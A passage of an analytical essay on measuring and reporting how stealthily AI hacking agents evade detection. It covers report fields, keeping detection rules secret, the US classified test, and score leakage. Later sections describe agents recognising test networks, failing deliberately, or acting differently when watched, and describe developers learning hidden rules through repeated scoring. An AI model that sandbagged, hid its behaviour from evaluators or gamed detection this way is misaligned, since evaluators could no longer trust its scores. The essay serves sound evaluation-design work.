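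AI 800-2 covers both language models and agents, and one of its three sections is about analysing and reporting results. The fields on the model, the harness, the counts and the uncertainty would fit naturally there. In NIST AI 800-3, a companion document on statistics, CAISI used results from 22 models on three benchmarks to show that a more detailed statistical model can often measure uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

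Existing guidance has a gap on the defenders' side. NIST's guidelines cover automated benchmarks, which have no place for a person who investigates alerts during an attack, and NIST expects to write separate guidelines for other types of evaluation. The International Network's guide doesn't cover the interpretation of results, which is where most mistakes with stealth scores happen. Evaluators who follow the guide are expected to record each change they make to a test, why they made it and how it affected the results. A stealth laboratory could do the same for changes to its detection rules.

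Reporting standards for dangerous capabilities are more developed in biology and chemistry. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a checklist for the reports that developers publish with new models. It makes a good case for keeping the list short, since developers usually write these reports under commercial time pressure, when mistakes are likely. Its questions about threat models would also apply to hacking tests, but a stealth version would need new ones about detection. The International Network notes that Europe's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to demonstrate validity and reproducibility. A laboratory would struggle to demonstrate either for a stealth score without describing the detection stack.

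#### One login in four formats

Technical formats can hold the underlying data, but each covers only part of a test. In the earlier invented run, for example, an agent logs in to a research server at minute 12 with an employee's account and sets off an alert.

Inspect, AISI's open-source testing software, would log the agent's side of this event. Its logs include the task, the model and its settings, the messages, the commands, the tokens used and the score. They can show that the agent issued the login command, but they don't include the target's telemetry unless the evaluator adds it. A log could therefore record a run as successful without showing that it set off an alert.

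A shared report could record the defenders' side of a test in the Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF), a common vocabulary for security records that has been a Linux Foundation project since 2024. OCSF gives a single name to facts that different products name differently, so two laboratories with different sensors can compare their records. It has separate record types for a login and for a detection. But it is designed for working security teams, who don't know in advance which activity belongs to an attacker, and it has no standard place for the goal of a test run or for an attack that nobody noticed.

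A Sigma rule identifier would show which rule raised the alert. Every rule in the public collection has an identifier and a priority level, and many list likely causes of false alarms. Those causes are described only in words, so the laboratory still has to measure the false-alarm rate on its own range. The record also needs to include the commit, because the collection keeps changing.

In MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue, the login would count as the use of a valid account. This label helps readers compare attacks on different networks, but it doesn't show whether defenders noticed the login. MITRE updates the catalogue in numbered versions, usually twice a year, so the report should give the version used.

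These formats are not linked to each other. A laboratory could link them with a small table that has one row per alert, giving the run, the time, the OCSF record, the Sigma rule and whether the alert counted as a detection. Another laboratory could then trace the score back to the login.

### Three published reports

The table shows how much of this information evaluators published in three reports from the summer and autumn of 2026. It covers the test on *The Last Ones* in AISI and CAISI's assessment of Kimi K3, the Evasion score in Irregular's assessment of GPT-6 Astra, and the six findings that open OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6. A field is marked "No score" if it would describe a number but OpenAI gives a verdict instead.

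| Field | AISI and CAISI | Irregular | OpenAI's opening findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | Partly: division of work not given | Partly: worked with OpenAI; payment not given | Stated: the developer itself |
| Scenario | Partly: no version number | Partly: domain named, challenges not described | Partly: "hardened" target, not defined |
| Detection stack | Stated: none | Missing | Missing |
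| Definition of detection | Stated: alerts carried no penalty | Missing | Missing |
| Counts | Stated | Partly: percentage only | No score |
| Excluded runs | Missing | Missing | No score |
| False alarms | Not needed | Missing | No score |
| Harness and budget | Partly: token limit only | Missing | No score |
| Model | Partly: safeguards described, no exact versions | Partly: name only | Partly: names only |
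| Results per run | Missing | Missing | No score |
| Uncertainty | Missing for this test | Missing | No score |
| Known faults | Partly: limits of the range | Missing | No score |

None of these evaluators had this list to work from, and OpenAI's card goes into more detail after its opening. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) likewise compared three developers' reports with a checklist, STREAM, that came out after them, partly to learn which items developers would find hard to supply. The same question is worth asking here.

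Irregular's report gives the least information about detection, although it is the only one of the three with a score that depends on it. A reader can partly reconstruct the definition of detection from several of Irregular's publications. Irregular could fill other gaps with one sentence giving the number of Evasion challenges, the runs per challenge and a confidence interval, which would reveal nothing about the challenges themselves.

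Irregular discloses more about its other tests in the same report. For FrontierCyber, it gives counts (86 of 226 challenges solved) and confirms that both models faced the same snapshot of the benchmark. It also says that a browser's content sandbox, a protective barrier, was switched off in one challenge, so the agent's attack wouldn't have fully compromised an ordinary browser. Details like this belong under known faults and limits.

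The Kimi K3 assessment also reports uncertainty for only some results. CAISI gives 95% confidence intervals for a separate test of writing exploits, and warns that Kimi K3's overall capability estimate is less certain than other models' because it rests on that single benchmark. CAISI gives no intervals for the average number of steps reached on *The Last Ones*. A table with one row for each of the ten attempts would show whether Kimi K3 usually stopped near its average or varied between getting much further and failing early.

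### A report in layers

Some fields can't be published in full because they would help attackers or spoil the test for later models. ISED suggests different levels of detail for the public, for trusted bodies such as government institutes, and for developers or system owners. A stealth report could use the same three levels.

The public summary would be the one-page record. It can identify the rule set without printing the rules, and describe the scenario without revealing a route through it. The main conditions should appear next to the score so that journalists are more likely to repeat them. Thesis9's article on Zero Energy did this, giving the test's main limitations immediately after reporting the 12 successful runs.

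The fuller version would go to other evaluators and contain the configuration files, the harness, the row of data for each run and the table that links alerts to detections. A second laboratory could then recalculate the score and set up most of the test. AISI already partly follows this two-layer approach, since its web summary of Zero Energy links to a longer paper, but both are public.

The restricted annex would hold any secret rules, the raw telemetry and the complete transcripts. Only people who need them to check or repeat the scoring would have access. Who counts as one of ISED's "system owners" needs some thought, because in a stealth test the weak system is often the defence. If a commercial product missed an agent, its vendor needs the details to fix it, but the AI developer may not need them.

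Two rules would stop the layers from misleading people. If the evaluator withholds a field, the public record should mark it "withheld" and name the layer that contains it, so readers don't assume nobody measured it. The public summary should also mention any fault that changes what the score means, even if the details stay in the annex. For most readers, a sentence such as "A configuration error let agents skip part of the network" is enough.

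Corrections also have to reach every layer. CAISI's Kimi K3 page was released on 23 July and updated on 12 August, but it doesn't list what changed. If the update had altered a score, a laboratory that copied the July figure couldn't easily tell. A version number and a one-line list of changes would solve this.

AISI lists the flexibility of report templates among the network's open questions, and ISED worries that rigid formats could encourage gaming or hold back new methods. Reports on stealth tests should probably be required to include the counts, the definition of detection and the stack's identifier, because nobody can interpret the score without them. Evaluators could have more freedom in describing the scenario and its faults, which differ too much between ranges for a fixed format.

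## Can detection methods stay secret while results stay comparable?

A restricted annex keeps detection rules secret, but a second laboratory that can't read it can't tell whether its stealth score of 30% means the same as the first laboratory's 30%. Laboratories can solve much of this problem by also scoring every run with a shared public rule set and letting somebody independent apply the secret rules. The American government's classified test currently offers outsiders neither scores from a shared public rule set nor independent scoring with the secret rules.

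### Reasons for secrecy

The most familiar argument for secrecy is that attackers could study published rules. A detection rule has no secret key to protect it once it is published, as a cipher does, so an intruder who has read it knows what raises the alert. The harm depends on who relies on the rule. The tools on AISI's staging platform also protect its live platform, so publishing their settings would weaken the live platform's defences. A laboratory that scores runs with the public Sigma rules gives attackers no new information by saying so. If a laboratory writes rules only for its own range, publishing them may spoil the test, but it exposes few real companies.

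Developers could also train models on published rules, deliberately or not, and a model might then do well against those rules without being stealthier elsewhere. A developer that wants a low score could instead train a model to do badly against them. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* reports a claim by the security company Armadin that its AI agents surpassed every public hacking benchmark within four weeks, using additional training and human expertise. The agents may have become better hackers, but an evaluator with only public tests can't easily tell general skill from preparation for the test. This difficulty is the best reason for keeping some scoring rules secret.

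Vendors have a fair commercial reason to keep their detection rules secret, since a competitor could copy them. A test score reveals little about how a product works, so this reason hardly justifies withholding it. Some software licences nevertheless forbid customers to publish performance tests. Such terms are called DeWitt clauses, after a computer scientist whose benchmark made Oracle's database look slow in the 1980s, and NSS Labs' lawsuit was partly about them. Before running a test, while nobody knows the result, an evaluator should ask for permission to publish it. Giving the product a code name in the published results is a weak substitute, because other laboratories can't tell whether they used the same product.

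Governments classify some methods because a detection rule can reveal how they learned about an attack. If an intelligence agency discovers a hacking group's new tool by reading the group's messages, publishing a rule for that tool would warn the group. This is a strong reason to hide that rule, but a much weaker reason to hide the number of runs, the definition of detection or the results on an ordinary range.

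### The case for open rules

Open detection rules get more testing than secret ones. Maintainers often correct the public Sigma rules after they cause false alarms on someone's network. A laboratory that keeps its rules secret has far fewer networks to find such faults on.

Outsiders can also check how useful open detection rules are. Virkud and colleagues needed access to commercial rules to find out how much of those rules' coverage came from low- and medium-risk ones, which a vendor's overall coverage figure would not have shown.

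The Sigma collection shows that defenders find shared rules useful even though attackers can read them. It's unclear whether sharing the rules also does harm, because nobody knows how many intruders have gone unnoticed after reading them.

Outside scrutiny matters for the rest of the test too. In the institutes' joint exercise, researchers found a wrong file name by reading transcripts. A classified test could contain the same kind of mistake, and far fewer people would be able to notice it.

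### The American classified test

President Trump ordered the classified test on 2 June 2026. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA had 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. They also had to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify after consulting other officials.

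The order also created a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. It doesn't authorise any mandatory licence or approval for new models.

The White House announced in early August that its AI framework was complete, but didn't publish it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft, according to The Next Web. The framework isn't classified, but an official quoted in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) said this didn't oblige the government to broadcast it to everyone.

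#### What outsiders can see

Most of what is known comes from people who attended the briefings. They told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, and doesn't clearly define either term. During the review, the government would keep models in high-security environments, limit which employees could use them and log all access. Officials also encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form, which should make the results more relevant to what the public gets.

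The public doesn't know which networks the agents attack in the NSA's tests, how many runs they make or whether any defender is present. The order refers only to "advanced cyber capabilities", which could mean breaking in unnoticed or just breaking in, so an NSA result might not include a stealth score.

Developers and researchers receive assessments only "as appropriate", and the order doesn't specify who decides what that means for a foreign institute or a private tester. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether any foreign government could become a trusted partner. The EU declined to comment and the UK didn't respond. Even a trusted partner would get early access to models, but not necessarily to the NSA's tests. AISI could therefore test the same model as the NSA and be unable to find out why their results differed.

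Companies outside the first group have similar difficulties. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies at the White House meeting had accepted the arrangement, while much of the industry still didn't know which models it covered. Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, objected to the designation itself, complaining that the NSA decides "through a classified benchmark you can't see or contest" (Breaking Defense, 2026). Developers can't refuse the designation, though they can refuse to hand over their models. The law firm Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts this process with the EU's AI Act, whose criteria for classifying risk are public.

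The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) makes the more practical criticism that no qualified outsider can catch errors, because the NSA's director both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as those run by MITRE and Carnegie Mellon University, do the assessment while government keeps the final decision. These centres already have secure facilities and don't depend on AI developers for money. The proposal would add a useful check without publishing secret rules, but foreign institutes may not regard a centre that works for the US Defense Department as neutral.

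#### Changes since August

In late August, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to every model. His remarks still left it unclear whether the programme was fully running or whether companies had begun to submit models, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026).

Classified testing predates the order. In May, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements that allowed testing in classified environments. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. In June, Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) responded to press reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings. Budd supported the NSA's role but asked the White House to let CAISI publish where possible, because open results help other researchers.

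If there was such an instruction, it wasn't a complete ban, since CAISI published its joint assessment of Kimi K3 with AISI on 23 July. But Moonshot planned to release Kimi K3 as an open model, and the framework excludes open models. American results for open models may therefore stay public while results for the leading closed models, which the government examines most closely, are withheld.

In October, the White House's AI task force began a 120-day review, which should end in mid-February 2027. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that the task force had asked the president's science advisers for a study of AI risks, including those to cybersecurity. In December, six companies agreed to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), the pledge is voluntary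 and sets no date for the auditors to finish. The auditors might improve the companies' own reporting, but the pledge doesn't let them examine the NSA's benchmark.

The NSA's checks may also be less voluntary than their label implies. VandeHei (2026) reported on 6 December, in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, that the agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". He names neither the models nor the reasons, so it isn't clear whether a benchmark result contributed. If one did, a score outsiders can't check has already affected which models reach the public.

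### Five ways to keep rules hidden

Laboratories have several ways to score runs with rules that they don't publish:

| Method | What it reveals | Whom others must trust | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public rules beside held-out rules | The public rules and the gap between two scores | The evaluator who applies the held-out rules | The two sets are too similar, or one is stricter |
| A trusted body that scores telemetry | Scores to everyone, telemetry to the body | The body, and the laboratories that send the records | A laboratory omits runs, or the body makes an unseen mistake |
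| Sealed software | Scores only, while the seal holds | The software's author and the maker of the seal | Somebody opens it, or runs it without limit |
| A fingerprint with later disclosure | Nothing at first, the rules later | The evaluator, until disclosure | The disclosure never comes |
| Rotation and retirement | Old rules | Whoever writes the replacements | Scores jump because the new rules differ |

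#### Held-out rules

An organiser can start with one pool of detection rules, publish a random half and keep the other half secret for scoring. Near-identical rules should go into the same half, or the public rules will reveal the secret ones. Every run then gets two scores from the same telemetry, one from each half.

A gap between the scores isn't proof of tuning, because one half may happen to be stricter. The organiser needs an older agent, trained before publication, for comparison. In this invented example, each agent makes 200 runs:

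| Undetected success rate | Public rules | Held-out rules | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older agent | 30% | 28% | 2 points |
| Newer agent | 55% | 33% | 22 points |

The newer agent improved by 25 points against the public rules but by only 5 against the held-out ones. Most of its apparent progress is therefore specific to the public rules, and training on them is the most likely explanation. A laboratory that never sees the held-out rules can still compare its public score with anyone else's, and the gap between the public and held-out results shows how far to trust that score.

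#### A trusted body

Laboratories could instead send their telemetry to a single body, which would apply the secret detection rules and return the scores. NIST's AI Technology Evaluation programme does something similar for other subjects. Data owners supply tasks that model developers can't see, and NIST tests the developers' models on them. It plans to publish each model's scores with their uncertainty (NIST, 2026). The programme began in July with three tests and results from one model. Its first tasks involve analysing images for quantum science, genomics and public safety (NIST, *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*), so the programme hasn't yet shown that the approach works for hacking.

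In a stealth version, security vendors and governments could supply the detection rules, and laboratories the telemetry. Everybody's scores would come from the same rules, so they would be more comparable than under any other method here. But the body would have to be competent, and laboratories would have to send it every run. It could check the records by asking for a reference attack with each batch, since it knows which alerts that attack should raise.

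If countries can't agree on one body, two institutes could each score the other's telemetry using their own secret rules, so that only the telemetry crosses the border. Bank supervisors already accept tests they didn't run, but they don't need comparable scores.

#### Sealed software

If a laboratory can't send its telemetry off site, the organiser can send it the detection rules in a sealed program that reads the records and returns only a score. Some processors can run such a program in a protected area of memory and give the organiser evidence that nobody has altered it. Researchers have repeatedly found weaknesses in this protection, so it isn't suitable for rules whose exposure would harm a real network.

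A sealed program can also be wrong without anyone noticing. If a laboratory's sensors name a field differently, the rules that depend on it will never match, and the agent will look very stealthy. The program should therefore first score a sample with a known answer. The laboratory's security staff must also let a program they can't inspect read their logs, and some will refuse.

#### Fingerprints

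An evaluator can keep its detection rules secret during a test and still prove later that it didn't change them after seeing the results. Before the test, it publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the file containing the rules, which is a string of 64 characters computed with a standard function called SHA-256. A year later it publishes the file, and anyone can check that the file produces the same string. Nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same string.

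The file should include a long random number. Otherwise, someone who suspected that the secret rules were an old version of the Sigma collection could fingerprint every old version and look for a match. The file also needs to contain the thresholds and the scoring program, because an evaluator could change the result by altering either one, even if the rules stayed the same.

The fingerprint doesn't show that the rules were good or that the evaluator applied them correctly. For that, the evaluator also has to fingerprint the telemetry and eventually let somebody rescore it. An evaluator could publish fingerprints of ten rule sets and later disclose only the one whose results it liked, so each test should have only one rule-set fingerprint, registered in advance.

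A government that never intends to publish its rules can still use this method with an ally. If both hold the classified file, they can compare fingerprints to confirm that their copies are identical. The public would learn only that both used the same rules.

#### Rotation and retirement

Secret detection rules become less useful with age, so the organiser can publish old ones and replace them. If it replaces a quarter of the rules at a time, the other three quarters still link the old scores to the new. It should also run some of the same agents against both versions of the rule set to help link the scores.

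Publishing detection rules when they are retired lets outsiders look for mistakes, but it can also hurt companies that still rely on them. Organisers should warn those companies first, and shouldn't promise to publish rules that protect a live network. Because each score reveals something about the rules, it would make more sense to retire them after a certain number of scored submissions than on a fixed timetable, although a timetable is simpler.

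### How repeated scoring leaks a hidden rule set

Machine-learning researchers have run into this problem with hidden test sets. Suppose a competition has 1,000 yes-or-no questions with secret answers and reports the exact score of each submission. An entrant submits 400 sheets of random answers and keeps the roughly 200 that score at least 50%. On average, those sheets are slightly better than chance on these questions. A new sheet that answers each question by majority vote among them will get about 64% right. On new questions, the same method would still get 50%.

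Blum and Hardt described this effect in *The Ladder* (2015). The entrant learned something about the hidden answers without learning anything about the subject, even though nobody disclosed an answer. A developer that repeatedly adjusts its model and has it scored against the same hidden rules can gradually do the same, without intending to cheat, by keeping the changes that improved the score.

#### Luck and learning

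Repeated scoring can distort a result in two ways, which need different remedies. The simpler one is luck. Suppose a developer wants a low stealth score and submits 20 versions of a model, all with a true undetected success rate of 30%. With 100 runs per version, the lowest score will on average be about 21%, and the developer can report only that version. Making 100 fresh runs of the chosen version would bring its expected score back to 30%.

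Singh, Nan and colleagues found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that Meta tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes, before releasing Llama 4. Published stealth scores should therefore state how many versions the developer submitted.

If the developer has adapted the model to the hidden rules, repeating the test won't reveal it, because the model will perform the same against those rules every time. Only a test with new rules would reveal the adaptation.

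#### Coarse scores and query limits

One way to limit the learning is to give less detailed feedback. Information theory measures information in bits, where one bit is the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question. A score with m possible values can carry at most log₂(m) bits:

| Feedback on 100 runs | Possible values | Most information per submission | After 20 submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
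| Exact number undetected | 101 | 6.7 bits | 133 bits |
| One of five bands | 5 | 2.3 bits | 46 bits |
| Pass or fail | 2 | 1 bit | 20 bits |

If an organiser picks 20 secret rules from a known list of 200, identifying all of them takes about 90 bits of information. Twenty exact scores could in principle reveal that much, but not if the scores were banded. In practice, scores would leak information more slowly because runs vary by chance, but a developer could gain an advantage without identifying every rule. Telling the developer which rule raised each alert would leak far more than any of these scores.

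Coarse feedback makes comparison harder, since two agents in the same band could differ by nearly 20 points. The organiser can avoid this trade-off by giving developers only bands while the rules are in use and publishing exact scores when it retires the rules.

Blum and Hardt's solution is to report a new score only when it beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin, so small lucky improvements produce no feedback. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues proposed another method in *The reusable holdout* (2015), which suits held-out rules well. The organiser compares the model's public score with its hidden one. If the two are close, the organiser returns the public score, which the developer could have calculated anyway. If they differ clearly, the organiser returns the hidden score with random noise added. A developer whose model scores similarly under both rule sets would therefore learn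 almost nothing about the hidden rules, however well the model did.

A limit of, say, three submissions a year per developer is easier to explain. But it has to include submissions made through contracted testers, and all laboratories that use the same rules have to share one count. Otherwise a developer could get three scores from each laboratory. The scoring body should also accept only complete runs by a named model, so that nobody can work out the rules by submitting invented telemetry.

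Reusing a test sometimes does less damage than theory suggests. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, a well-known image collection, after years of competition on the original. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models ranked in much the same order, and the researchers attributed most of the fall to harder images. A stealth test is probably more easily damaged by reuse, because it may have only a few dozen hidden rules, compared with 50,000 images in the original ImageNet test, and developers may have a lot at stake.

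### Test environments that agents recognise

Even if the detection rules stay secret, agents may learn to recognise the test network, and this becomes more likely as more laboratories use it. In a similar case, one agent recognised AISI from inside a test environment.

*Evasive Intelligence* (Aonzo, Francillon and colleagues, 2026) compares this with a long-standing problem in the study of malicious software, some of which behaves harmlessly when it detects that researchers are watching. The paper doesn't claim that AI agents are malicious, only that test conditions become part of an agent's input, so its behaviour during a test may not represent its behaviour elsewhere. The paper considers this plausible when an agent works over many steps, can examine its surroundings and gains something by looking safe. Any hacking agent on a cyber range meets the first two conditions, but whether it gains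 by looking safe depends on how developers train and select their models. The paper describes the existing evidence as preliminary and from controlled settings.

Recognising a test could raise or lower an agent's stealth score. An agent that concludes the network is fake may work carelessly, because an alarm there harms nobody, and its score would understate how stealthy it could be. An agent that expects close observation may be unusually careful. An agent might also fail deliberately, which would lower its undetected success rate whatever its real ability. If two models react differently, they could be ranked wrongly, and every laboratory using the same range might get the same wrong ranking.

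Aonzo and colleagues recommend testing under several versions of the harness and environment and reporting the worst case, which for a stealth test is the version with the highest undetected success rate. Their suggested variations include different logging modes, but a stealth laboratory can't adopt these as they are, because different logs can change how many alerts the same actions raise. It could instead vary the simulated company's name, staff and documents while keeping the sensors and rules fixed. If the score then varies by more than chance would explain, the agent is probably responding to how the test looks.

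They also suggest treating an agent's checks on its environment as a warning sign. This is difficult with hacking agents, because exploring an unfamiliar network is a normal part of their task. More usefully, they suggest that evaluators run the agent on a realistic copy of a working system, with irreversible actions blocked, and compare its behaviour with the standard test. AISI's staging platform offers something close to this. If an agent is much quieter on such a system than on a range, its range score is a poor guide to how it behaves elsewhere.

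Reporting only the worst case biases results upward, because the highest of several scores is partly due to chance. Suppose an agent's true undetected success rate is 30% in every version of the environment, and it is run 50 times in each. The highest score will average about 34% with two versions and about 38% with six. A laboratory that tries more versions will therefore, on average, make the same agent look more dangerous, even if the agent never recognised anything. Laboratories should agree on the versions beforehand, publish all the scores and repeat the worst version with fresh runs.
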